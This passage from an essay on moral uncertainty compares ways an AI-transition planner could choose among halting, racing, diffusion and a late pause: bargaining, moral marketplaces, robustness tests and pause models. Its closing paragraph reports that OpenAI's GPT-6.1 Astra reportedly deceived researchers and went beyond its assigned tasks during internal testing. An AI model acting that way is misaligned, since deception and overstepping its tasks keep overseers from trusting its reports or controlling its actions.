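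Economists have a more general objection, which is that Nash's solution can conflict with standard conditions for rational choice. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), an arbitrator has to give an item to one of two people, and Nash's solution is to flip a coin. Someone who maximizes expected utility would do that only if she didn't mind who got the item. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that no method of combining preferences can both meet its rationality condition and agree with Nash's solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that their model violates a standard axiom of rational choice, but they don't count this against it, because any rule that really differs from maximizing expected choiceworthiness has to violate at least one.

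The lottery also has practical drawbacks for the AI planner. If all the views share the 0 to 100 scale, its expected choiceworthiness is only 47.4, compared with 56.5 for diffusion. She would also have no reason to stick with the plan she draws. Drawing diffusion, for example, doesn't change her credences or the scores, so the model still recommends the lottery and she would have to draw again.

One possible defence of randomizing is that if many people do it, the overall result will almost certainly be close to a proportional split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this defence but prefer to solve the problem for a single agent first. The defence might work for thousands of donors, but a civilization goes through the AI transition only once.

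Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider a version without real randomness, in which the planner picks the option most likely to win the lottery. Here that is the race, which has a 45 per cent chance. So when the representatives can't find a deal, the rule is equivalent to My Favourite Option and has the same faults. A planner who gets the lottery as her answer would do better to treat it as a failure to agree and look for a plan that more of the views can accept.

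### Adding the late pause

With the scores from the previous section, the late pause improves on the lottery by 29 points for the longtermist, 34.5 for the person-affecting representative, 10.5 for the partialist and 17 for the libertarian. Its product is

29^0.40 × 34.5^0.30 × 10.5^0.15 × 17^0.15 ≈ 24.

Each of the other three plans leaves at least one view worse off than the lottery would, and mixing any of them with the late pause lowers the product. The late pause is therefore the solution, and the planner can choose it without randomizing.

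The planner might still have to gamble if a view gained less from the deal. If the partialist scored the late pause at 49, just below the lottery's 49.5, the formula would assign a probability of about 89 per cent to the late pause and 11 per cent to the race. The chance of a race serves only to win the partialist over. A real government would probably offer him something more useful, such as priority for domestic chipmakers, but the formula can select that deal only if the planner includes it among the options.

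### Compared with normalized expected choiceworthiness

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly compare their model with the normalized version of expected choiceworthiness. The two methods often give the same result, as with the late pause in the running example. Neither requires a prior exchange rate between the views.

Bargaining makes it harder for a view with little credence to determine the choice, but this can still happen with some disagreement points. Suppose one view has 0.99 credence, another has 0.01, and they favor different plans. If failing to agree would be 200 times as bad as giving way by the first view's standards, but only slightly worse than giving way by the second's, the formula selects the second view's plan. The first view's representative is in a weak bargaining position because she has much more to lose if they fail to agree.

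Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think their model has two disadvantages. One is that it balances gains across views but ignores how risky each plan is. Maximizing the product of the gains is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of their logarithms, so an extra point counts for more on a view that has gained little, and the model favours plans that are fairly good on every view. But it uses only each view's expected score. A longtermist score of 75 could come from a plan that is certain to go fairly well, or from one with a 75 per cent chance of the best result and a 25 per cent chance of the worst. The model treats these plans alike, even if the worst result would be a disaster on every view. It can also rate tossing a weighted coin for a whole charity budget as highly as dividing the budget 60 to 40, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations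 would be just as happy with the coin.

The other disadvantage is that the result depends on which decisions the planner considers together. For example, Jenny has equal credence in two views and faces two choices. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. A utilitarian view slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. A common-sense view strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If Jenny makes each choice separately, the result is a coin toss for each, which is worth 0 on both views. If she makes them together, the result is that she lets the two die and gives to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 on both views. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem as long as every view treats the two issues as separable.

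Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are all the plans she can decide on now. She can easily settle both questions at once, so she should, although she can't settle every choice she will make for the rest of her life. This rule is sensible for one person but harder to apply to a government, because a later government may undo its decisions.

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that their bargaining model was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the 2024 published version, they considered it an open question which was better. For the AI planner, the choice of method matters most when no good compromise is available. Normalized expected choiceworthiness then recommends diffusion, while bargaining may recommend a lottery, depending on the disagreement point.

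### Options that nobody would choose

Under both methods, the choice can depend on which options the planner lists. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who is choosing between four grant applications. He isn't sure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
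| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views. If he considers only the first three applications, variance normalization and bargaining from each view's worst score both favour eradicating the disease. When he adds the rat experiments, both methods favour the cash transfers instead, even though he would never fund the experiments.

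With normalization, including the experiments raises the standard deviation of the all-creatures scores from about 4 to 28, so the differences between the other applications count for much less on that view. With bargaining, including them lowers the view's worst score from 10 to −50. The gain over that score rises from 0 to 60 for cash and from 5 to 65 for disease eradication, so the difference between the two hardly matters any more. Abdullah can solve the problem by leaving out any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the rest.

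This solution doesn't help with new options that deserve consideration. Adding the late pause lowers the standard deviation of the longtermist scores from 41.1 to about 37.6 and that of the libertarian scores from 41.1 to about 35.6. This increases the libertarian view's weight relative to the longtermist view's by about 6 per cent. The change doesn't affect the result here, since the late pause has a normalized total of 0.48 and the next option, diffusion, has 0.04, but it could decide a closer choice.

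The late pause leaves the bargaining lottery unchanged because no view ranks it first. The lottery would change if a view had a new first choice. For example, if the partialist came to prefer a more aggressive race, he would expect more from the lottery and could demand more in return for a deal, which is an odd reason to give his view more influence.

### Giving each view a share of the resources

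Kaczmarek and colleagues use a different disagreement point in what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. They give each view's representative a share of the planner's resources in proportion to her credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with one another, and a deal goes ahead only if everyone involved prefers it to spending separately.

The marketplace approach explains why many morally uncertain people divide their donations between causes. The billionaire donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna seem to do something similar through their grant-making organization, Open Philanthropy. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely supports dividing donations. Suppose a donor has 0.60 credence in a view on which a dollar spent on deworming children is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 0.40 in a view on which the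 reverse is true. Moving 1 per cent of the money from soup kitchens to deworming always raises expected choiceworthiness by 0.8, so deworming gets everything. Under the marketplace approach, the donor gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

An AI funder who divides her money between opposing views in proportion to her credence in each could waste most of it. Suppose she has $10 million, 0.60 credence in a view that supports the halt and 0.40 in one that supports the race. If she gives $6 million to campaigners for a treaty and $4 million to campaigners against it, $4 million on each side may cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor with the same problem, who is torn between a charity that raises the birth rate and one that lowers it. Malaria nets have some value under both of the donor's views, so the representatives of those views agree to spend everything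 on nets.

The next table applies their numbers to the AI funder. Each million spent on a campaign is worth 10 on the view that supports it and −10 on the other, and each million spent on protecting laboratories from theft is worth 3 on both. (These values are illustrative, not estimates.)

| How the funder spends $10 million | Pro-halt view | Pro-race view |
|---|---|---|
| $6m for the halt, $4m for the race | 20 | −20 |
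| $2m for the halt, $8m for security | 44 | 4 |
| $1.2m for the halt, $8.8m for security | 38 | 14 |
| $10m for security | 30 | 30 |

Both representatives prefer any of the last three options to spending separately. Nash's formula picks the one with $1.2 million for the halt. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give the representatives equal power in the formula, because the shares already reflect the planner's credences.)

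Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, points out that such a trade may fail if one side has much more money, since a side with £1,000 might rather outspend a side with £1 than compromise. This holds if the only possible deal covers all the money. But if each side moves just £1 from its campaign to something they both value, the campaigns' net effect stays the same and both sides gain. Trade is impossible only if the sides share no such cause, or if the cause they share can't use small amounts of money.

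### Trading money, time and influence

Harry Lloyd, a co-author of the marketplace paper, develops a similar idea in more detail in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In his version, the representatives own shares of the planner's working hours as well as her money. A student with some credence in longtermism and some in a view that gives priority to global health could split both her career and her donations, but she probably wouldn't do well at two half-careers. If the longtermist representative wants her to work on AI safety and the global health representative mainly wants donations, they can trade so that the first gets more of her hours and the second gets more of her salary. If the AI safety job has to be full-time and the longtermist doesn't have enough to trade for all her hours, she may have to take a better-paid job and divide the donations.

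The representatives can also trade influence over later decisions, which would suit an organization planning its lobbying. In an example adapted from Lloyd, a group has 100 hours to use this year and 100 next year. It can lobby for an inspections bill this year and a medicines bill next year, or do background research in either year.

| Value of one hour | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections bill, this year only | 10 | 1 |
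| Background research, either year | 2 | 2 |
| Medicines bill, next year only | 1 | 10 |

If you give the two views equal credence, each view's representative controls 50 hours a year. If they act separately, half of each year's hours go to research and each view gets 750. If they agree to spend all of this year's hours on inspections and all of next year's on medicines, each view gets 1,100.

Lloyd doesn't use Nash's formula, partly because it puts risk-averse views at a disadvantage. Suppose a donor has 0.60 credence in a risk-averse view that supports global health and 0.40 in a view that supports future generations. With a lottery as the disagreement point, the health view's representative would accept less than 60 per cent of the money to avoid the chance of getting none, and in Lloyd's example the formula gives her only about half. When a trade is possible, Lloyd tentatively has each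 representative rank the acceptable deals, then chooses the deal whose lowest ranking by any representative is highest. This method also works for moral views that only rank options.

### When the planner can't divide the choice

If a government stopped 40 per cent of laboratories and let the rest race, the result might be worse on every view than stopping them all or letting them all race.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this point with a flooded mine. Ten giraffes are in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Someone can use her bricks to block either shaft, saving all the animals in it while those in the other drown. If she divides the bricks between the shafts, all the animals die, and if she does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She gives equal credence to the view that all these animals count equally and the view that a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe.

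Splitting the bricks is absurd, so the representatives get lottery tickets instead of shares. Without a deal, they each have an even chance of blocking their preferred shaft, which is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so they agree to it. (The published table gives 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors, but they would still agree.)

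This is a Jackson case, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which someone should choose an option she knows is not the best, because trying for the best would be reckless. In Lloyd's version with money, two representatives both get 0 if they each spend 50 units on their own favourite, but they get 900 each if they put all 100 units into their shared second choice.

The late pause is a similar compromise. If it isn't available, an AI planner who uses lottery tickets is back to the lottery over the halt, the race and diffusion. Shares and trades can help her divide a research or lobbying budget, but not decide which of those three plans a government should adopt.

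Lloyd accepts that, on this approach, how much is at stake on one view compared with another makes no difference. If a planner decided that everything that matters on one view matters 100 times more than she had thought, that view's representative would still get the same share and make the same trades. He defends this by denying that we can compare values across theories at all, but this is hard to believe of the longtermist and person-affecting views. However, letting stakes affect the shares would bring back the problem of swamping.

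## Testing plans for robustness across views

The rules so far combine the views and pick whichever plan comes out best overall. A more cautious planner might care more about avoiding a terrible plan than finding the best one. She would look for a robust plan, meaning one that is not very bad under any credible view, even if another plan scores higher on average.

### Three tests

She can test for robustness in several ways:

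- **Worst score.** She finds the lowest score that any view gives each plan, and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest.
- **Largest regret.** A plan's regret on a view is how far it falls short of the best available plan by that view's standard. She chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule economists call minimax regret.
- **Acceptability.** As in the moral parliament's approval vote, she adds up her credences in the views that score the plan at or above a threshold.

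With the illustrative scores from the running example, including those for the late pause, the results are:

| Plan | Worst score | Largest regret | Acceptable at 50 or more | Acceptable above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Race | 0 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion | 30 | 70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Late pause | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The late pause does best unless the threshold is above 75, when the race does best. If the late pause isn't available, diffusion has the highest worst-case score and the lowest maximum regret.

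The first two columns are not independent evidence. Every view gives its favourite plan 100, so a plan's largest regret is always 100 minus its worst score. The two tests can disagree if the planner keeps the scores as they were before rescaling, with extinction at 0 and each view's best outcome at 100. (The libertarian scores leave out extinction, so the next table has only the other three views.)

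| Plan | Longtermist | Person-affecting | Partialist | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 90 | 45 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| Race | 70 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 20 |
| Diffusion | 78 | 62.5 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 19.6 |
| Late pause | 85 | 67.5 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 11.2 |

The race now has the highest worst score, while the late pause still has the smallest maximum regret. Every plan gets its lowest score on the partialist view, so the worst-score test ranks the plans as that view does, even though the planner has only 0.15 credence in it. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each plan with the best one on the same view. It requires her to compare differences in value across views, but not levels.

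Like normalization and bargaining, though, regret depends on which options the planner lists. Suppose someone adds an all-out race to the original three plans. On the 0 to 100 scale, it scores 140 on the partialist view, −10 on the longtermist view, 50 on the person-affecting view and 0 on the libertarian view. Diffusion's largest regret rises from 70 to 110, because the best score on the partialist view is now 140 instead of 100. The ordinary race's largest regret stays at 100, so the planner switches from diffusion to the ordinary race, even though she would not choose the all-out race itself, whose largest regret is 110.

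### What the threshold means

The late pause has more support than any other plan at every threshold above 30 and up to 75. It is acceptable on all the views at thresholds up to 50, on views with a total credence of 0.85 up to 60, and on views with a total credence of 0.70 up to 75. The planner's choice therefore depends on whether she thinks a plan has to be close to ideal or only tolerable.

Setting the threshold is a moral judgement. In the example's forecasts, a longtermist score of 50 corresponds to a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and a score of 75 to a 15 per cent risk. A planner who sets the threshold at 50 assumes that a longtermist should find a 20 per cent risk of extinction acceptable. Many longtermists, and many other people, would call such a plan terrible.

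On the 0 to 100 scale, whether a plan is acceptable also depends on which other plans are available. If the halt became impossible and the planner rescaled the remaining scores, the late pause would drop from 60 to 43 on the partialist view and from 50 to 17 on the libertarian view. The share of credence in views that score it at 50 or more would fall from 1.00 to 0.70, although the plan would be the same. She could avoid this by stating the thresholds as outcomes, such as a maximum risk of extinction or a maximum number of years of emergency powers, which would also show people what she was asking holders of each view to accept.

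### Which views can block a plan

The worst-score and regret tests ignore how likely a view is to be right. Suppose the planner has 0.001 credence in a view that forbids all work on more capable AI, and therefore scores the halt 100 and every other plan 0. Including this view gives all four plans a worst score of 0 and a largest regret of 100, so the tests can no longer help her choose between them, even though she thinks the view is almost certainly false.

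She could ignore views below some minimum credence, but that brings back the counting problem from My Favourite Theory. With a minimum of 0.20, she drops the partialist and libertarian views, and the late pause's worst score rises from 50 to 75. If she then splits the person-affecting view into two versions with 0.15 credence each, both versions fall below the minimum. That leaves only the longtermist view, under which the halt scores highest.

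She also can't fix the regret test by weighting each regret by her credence and adding up the results. The late pause would then have an expected regret of 26.5, diffusion 43.5, the race 49 and the halt 60. Each figure is 100 minus the plan's expected choiceworthiness, so the test would always rank the plans in the same order as expected choiceworthiness does.

The tests are probably more useful for flagging problems with a plan than for choosing one. If another rule selects a plan that scores close to 0 on some view, the planner can check how credible the view is, which features of the plan cause the low score, and whether changing the plan would fix the problem.

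### A regret test in climate policy

Climate economists have a similar moral dispute, over how much to discount costs and benefits that fall on later generations. A standard formula for the discount rate is

δ = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is how much less a planner values people's well-being because it comes later, η reflects how much she dislikes inequality in consumption, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Growth is a factual matter, but ρ and η are moral choices. The economist William Nordhaus set ρ at 3 per cent and recommended modest cuts in emissions, while Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1 per cent and recommended fast, deep ones.

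DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, avoided settling on one discount rate by considering seven, from 1 to 7 per cent, along with six climate models. They found the cheapest emissions path under each of the 42 combinations, counting both the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. They then added a policy of no cuts and calculated, for each combination, how much more each of the 43 policies would cost than the best one.

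Under each of nine sets of assumptions about costs and damage, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret was one designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent. In seven of the nine cases, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C even in the climate model with the strongest response to emissions.

A low discount rate probably wins because people who discount little have much more to regret. In one of the study's illustrations, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, climate change costs 0.51 per cent of the present value of future world output under the best policy and 0.79 per cent without any emissions cuts. At a rate of 1 per cent, those figures are 3.51 and 42.02 per cent. Making no cuts therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points to the cost at the higher rate and 38.5 at the lower rate.

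This is like a mild form of the swamping problem, since the test's result was 2 per cent and not the lowest rate available. An AI planner would face a more severe form if she put the longtermist view on a common scale with the others. If a longtermist point is again worth w points on the other views, the late pause's regret on the longtermist view is 25w, while the halt's largest regret is 100, so the halt wins once w is above 4. The test doesn't use credences, so the halt wins even if her credence in longtermism is tiny. This means minimax regret can be more fanatical than expected choiceworthiness.

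DeCanio and colleagues defend the rule partly as a way to build consensus. If citizens disagree about what they owe to later generations, the rule limits how far policy can fall short by any citizen's standard. That is a good reason for a government to consider it but, as with opinion polls, a rule that is fair to citizens may not suit a single planner who is unsure which values are right.

Moral assumptions can matter more than factual ones. Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026), in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, worked out the best climate policies under each of several principles of justice. Uncertainty about values explained over half of the variation in how much the world should cut emissions by 2050. Uncertainty about society and the economy came next, and uncertainty about the climate's response mattered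 least. Prioritarian policies, which give extra weight to the worse off, required deeper cuts than utilitarian ones and put more of the burden on rich regions.

In an earlier study, *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2025) instead started by fixing a limit on total emissions that would keep warming below 2°C, then compared utilitarian and prioritarian ways of sharing it out. An AI planner could likewise fix a maximum risk of extinction and compare only the plans that stay under it. Her four views would imply different maximums, though, so she would still need a way to choose one.

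### Changing the credences

A robust choice should also hold up under modest changes in the planner's credences in different moral views. She should test these changes separately from changes in her forecasts. Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) point out in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* that separating them helps people see whether they need more evidence or a debate about values to resolve a deadlock.

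With only the original three plans, diffusion has the highest expected choiceworthiness. That result is based on a libertarian who objects to coercion. A libertarian who objects to imposed risk might score the halt 100, the race 0 and diffusion 40. If the planner moves a fraction f of her 0.15 libertarian credence to this second version, the totals become 40 + 15f for the halt, 51 − 6f for the race and 56.5 − 9f for diffusion.

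| Libertarian credence moved | Halt | Race | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 51 | 56.5 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 48 | 52 |
| 75% | 51.3 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| 100% | 55 | 45 | 47.5 |

The halt overtakes diffusion when f is above 16.5/24, or about 69 per cent. That threshold is only about 0.10 of her total credence, and few people could say with confidence whether they were above or below it.

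Changing one view at a time can also make a choice look safer than it is. Suppose some of the planner's partialist credence belongs to a version on which the race is likely to ruin her country. On this version, the halt scores 100, the race scores 0, and diffusion stays at 30. If she moves all her partialist credence to this version and leaves the libertarian view alone, the halt reaches only 55 and diffusion still wins with 56.5. But if she shifts credence within both views, the halt wins once about 42 per cent of each has moved.

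The late pause is much less sensitive. If all the libertarian credence moved to the version that objects to imposed risk, and that version scored the late pause 0, the pause's expected choiceworthiness would fall from 73.5 to 66, still above the halt's 55. Its worst score, however, would drop from 50 to 0. A libertarian of this kind could well score it that low, because a fast advance exposes everyone to danger before the pause begins.

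### Directions that many views share

Another approach is to look for features of a good plan that people with different values would all want. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the importance people already give to, for example, economic equality, without trying to settle how much it should matter. Someone who now gives equality an importance of X should then give it f(X), where f is the same simple function for many different starting points. They compare the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point showing which way to move. People with different values start at different points, but their arrows may point in similar directions.

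They derive 12 such directions from what would be unusual about the transition, and sort them into four groups:

| Group | What is unusual | What becomes more important |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous growth and much longer lives may be possible | Reaching safe superintelligence, and reaching it soon |
| Efficiency | The risk of extinction is not very small | Safety techniques and a cautious approach |
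| Efficiency | A failure to cooperate could be catastrophic | The ability to take drastic stabilizing measures if necessary |
| Efficiency | Change may be too fast for existing institutions | Avoiding chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | A share of the benefits for everyone |
| Allocation | Great wealth makes generosity cheap | A guaranteed minimum for many different values |
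| Allocation | Wealth and power may shift or become concentrated | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds may suffer unseen and in huge numbers | Preventing their mistreatment |
| Population | Digital minds may copy themselves rapidly | Coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | Wisdom and technical understanding |
| Process | Events may move very fast | Quick decisions, or the ability to slow events down |
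| Process | Familiar norms may stop working | Rules that can adapt |

The case for sharing the benefits of superintelligence starts with fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears her share of the risk, so she should get some of the benefit if it goes well. Self-interest supports sharing too. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so they have reason to agree in advance to share the gains, as a kind of insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think power works similarly, in that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's.

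The process group includes norms such as consent. If an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement would no longer be enough to make a deal fair. Democracy has a similar weakness if digital minds can vote, because a group of them could win elections by making copies of themselves.

The guaranteed minimum, which Bostrom and colleagues call "epsilon-magnanimity", is especially useful to a morally uncertain planner. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, it hardly matters whether the people in charge care a lot about a cause or only a little, as long as they care at all. They note that a moral parliament would probably support the minimum, because it could satisfy many views that have few delegates while using very little of the wealth. This works only for values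 that money can satisfy and that nobody opposes. A small share of the world's wealth can't satisfy a partialist who wants his country to dominate or a libertarian who objects to a ban.

People can also agree on the direction of change and still disagree about where to end up. If one person gives equality an importance of 10 and another gives it 90, and both add 10, they are still 80 apart. They may also disagree about the direction, since safety may require delay while progress requires speed. Bostrom and colleagues let each person's values determine the balance between reaching superintelligence eventually and reaching it soon, but longtermist and person-affecting planners disagree about that balance. Stabilizing measures may include worldwide surveillance or a single global authority, which many libertarians would consider a disaster in itself.

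Some of the agreement across views comes from how the directions were chosen. The list excludes any recommendation that nobody would want everyone to follow. For instance, if superintelligence gave two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, "attack each other more" would be left out. This exclusion is reasonable for advice to the whole world, but it removes much of what a national partialist cares about.

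The directions are still a useful checklist for improving a plan. A plan to race that also guaranteed foreigners a share of the gains would be better on the person-affecting view and no worse on the longtermist one. Even the partialist might accept it if the share were small.

### A ranked list of heuristics

A shorter list comes from Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk. Its *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies that roughly match diffusion, the race and the halt. It judges them by four goals, in order of priority:

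1. Prevent human extinction and permanent futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing.
2. Prevent the world from getting stuck with values or institutions that fall far short of its potential, such as an authoritarian surveillance state, and keep things no worse than in today's Western liberal democracies.
3. Avoid locking in any values unnecessarily, even good ones.
4. Protect the world against existential risks while leaving room for different values and for further moral and political progress.

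The group describes these as heuristics rather than a moral theory, and thinks a strategy that satisfies them is "likely robustly beneficial across common moral views". We can test that claim against the four views in the running example.

A longtermist could accept nearly all of the list, because it puts avoiding extinction first and the other goals concern the long-run future. Someone with a person-affecting view also wants to avoid extinction, but the list leaves out how long people now alive will live and how soon they will get better medicine, so a halt could meet all four goals after everyone alive today had died of old age.

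The national partialist finds nothing in the goals about who leads. An American partialist may accept Western liberal democracy as the standard for an acceptable future, but a Chinese partialist may see that standard as a win for the other side. The libertarian shares the concern about authoritarian rule but would object that the goals don't limit what governments may do to achieve them. If the goals are strictly ranked, a government could even accept a surveillance state to reduce the risk of extinction slightly.

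A strict ranking also gives an awkward result in the running example. The halt has the lowest risk of extinction, at 10 per cent, compared with 15 for the late pause, 22 for diffusion and 30 for the race. If no plan leads to a future dominated by suffering, the halt wins on the first goal alone, although it scores 0 on three of the four views.

The *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* doesn't reach that conclusion. It treats the strategy closest to diffusion as the default where it can work, partly because a race concentrates power and a moratorium gives up a technology that could be hugely beneficial. But the list of heuristics leaves out those lost benefits, even though the recommendation relies on them. Adding early benefits for existing people and limits on coercion would make the list fairer to the four views. It would also make the ranking much harder to agree on, since the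 views differ mainly in how they weigh those two things against the risk of extinction.

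## Compromise plans and keeping options open

The late pause beats the other plans under several of the rules, but its scores assume that the pause goes as intended. Three other compromises also have support from people with quite different values: a ban on superintelligence that leaves narrow AI alone, cooperative development that puts defence first, and building the means to halt without halting yet.

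### Why the pause comes late

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a general AI system at or above human level that is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate wait after that. In Phase 1, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the dangerous one will look like. In Phase 2, they can study the real system under restrictions, raise its abilities slowly and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", which shrinks as researchers run out of easy problems.

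| Part of the pause | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| 2b | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | About the same as in Phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow |

On these assumptions, the best pause for people now alive usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Beyond that, people keep dying at the same rate while each extra year adds less safety. It can even make sense to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the productive months sooner.

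The model assumes the windfall, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that early human-level systems will do much for safety research. These systems may not be trustworthy, and may not be able to solve the safety problem for much smarter systems. More capable systems would have a better chance, but would also be more dangerous to build.

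Researchers can also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In one version of Bostrom's model, the planner starts out thinking that the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the planner's average estimate of the risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers it to about 24 per cent, and a fail raises it to about 64 per cent.

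The planner therefore needs a policy rather than a launch date. She launches the system if it keeps passing its tests and otherwise continues working on it. Unless the system was very dangerous to begin with, the best policy typically leads her to launch within a year or two.

These tests are crude, however. A system with a 10 per cent risk has a 59 per cent chance of passing five tests in a row, and one with a 20 per cent risk has a 33 per cent chance. Five passes would therefore leave the planner unsure which system she had, even though that difference in risk is enough to change a longtermist's choice of plan in the running example.

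The length of the pause also depends on events outside AI labs. If nearly human-level AI helps people make bioweapons or starts a war, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. Progress in longevity medicine would allow a longer pause.

### If the pause fails

Suppose the pause fails with probability q, and a failed pause has the same score as the race on every view. With the earlier illustrative scores, the late pause's expected choiceworthiness is 73.5 − 22.5q.

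| Chance of failure | Longtermist | Person-affecting | Partialist | Libertarian | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 73.5 |
| 0.25 | 56.3 | 92.5 | 70 | 47.5 | 67.9 |
| 0.50 | 37.5 | 95 | 80 | 45 | 62.3 |
| 0.75 | 18.8 | 97.5 | 90 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 51 |

Diffusion scores 56.5, which beats the late pause only when q is above about 0.76. The longtermist should stop supporting the late pause at a much lower q. Her score for it falls below the 46 she expects from the lottery over first choices once q is above about 0.39, and below the 40 she gives diffusion once q is above about 0.47.

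A pause could easily have a 39 per cent chance of failing. To succeed, it needs the leading developer to stop, its rivals to stop, and governments to resist ending it early. If each of these has an independent 85 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is about 61 per cent.

The person-affecting and partialist scores rise with q because both views prefer the race. The longtermist would therefore be bargaining with people who gain if the deal collapses. She has good reason to insist on inspections and penalties before she gives up the halt.

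A pause can also fail by never ending. If a permanent pause is worthless to the longtermist, each percentage point of risk that the pause becomes permanent lowers its value to her by 4.25 points. She should prefer the lottery once that risk is above about 7 per cent. She can therefore tolerate a much higher chance of the pause collapsing than of it lasting forever.

Bostrom explains how a pause might last forever even if nobody wants that. People may put off the launch each time its date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, by which time a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Competition would probably prevent a permanent pause, unless one government or international body controlled the timing.

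### How pauses do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Badly written rules may lead companies to spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing for safety. Work may also move to less careful developers or to secret military projects, especially if the rules exempt national security.

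Some of the harm might appear only after the pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ends, and society would have had no practice with intermediate systems. The machinery governments build to enforce the pause could also remain after it ends and push the world towards totalitarianism, the outcome the libertarian fears most.

How likely these harms are depends on who pauses, and it is hard to ensure that a pause lasts long enough without some risk that it lasts too long. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, then resume development when a rival catches up. This needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself, but it can't last longer than the lead. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more danger of bureaucracy, militarization and abuse of power. An international prohibition can last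 longest and may avoid the military loophole, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

### Do pauses hold?

A pause by the leader would be short at present. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone. They also estimate that a deal between the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before a third country caught up, unless the two countries enforced it globally. Six or seven months is enough for the very fast progress at the start of Phase 2 in Bostrom's scheme, but not for the year of fast progress after that.

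Openly released models make the problem worse, because the best of them are only months behind the leading closed models and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Companies sometimes hold a system back. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal testing, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

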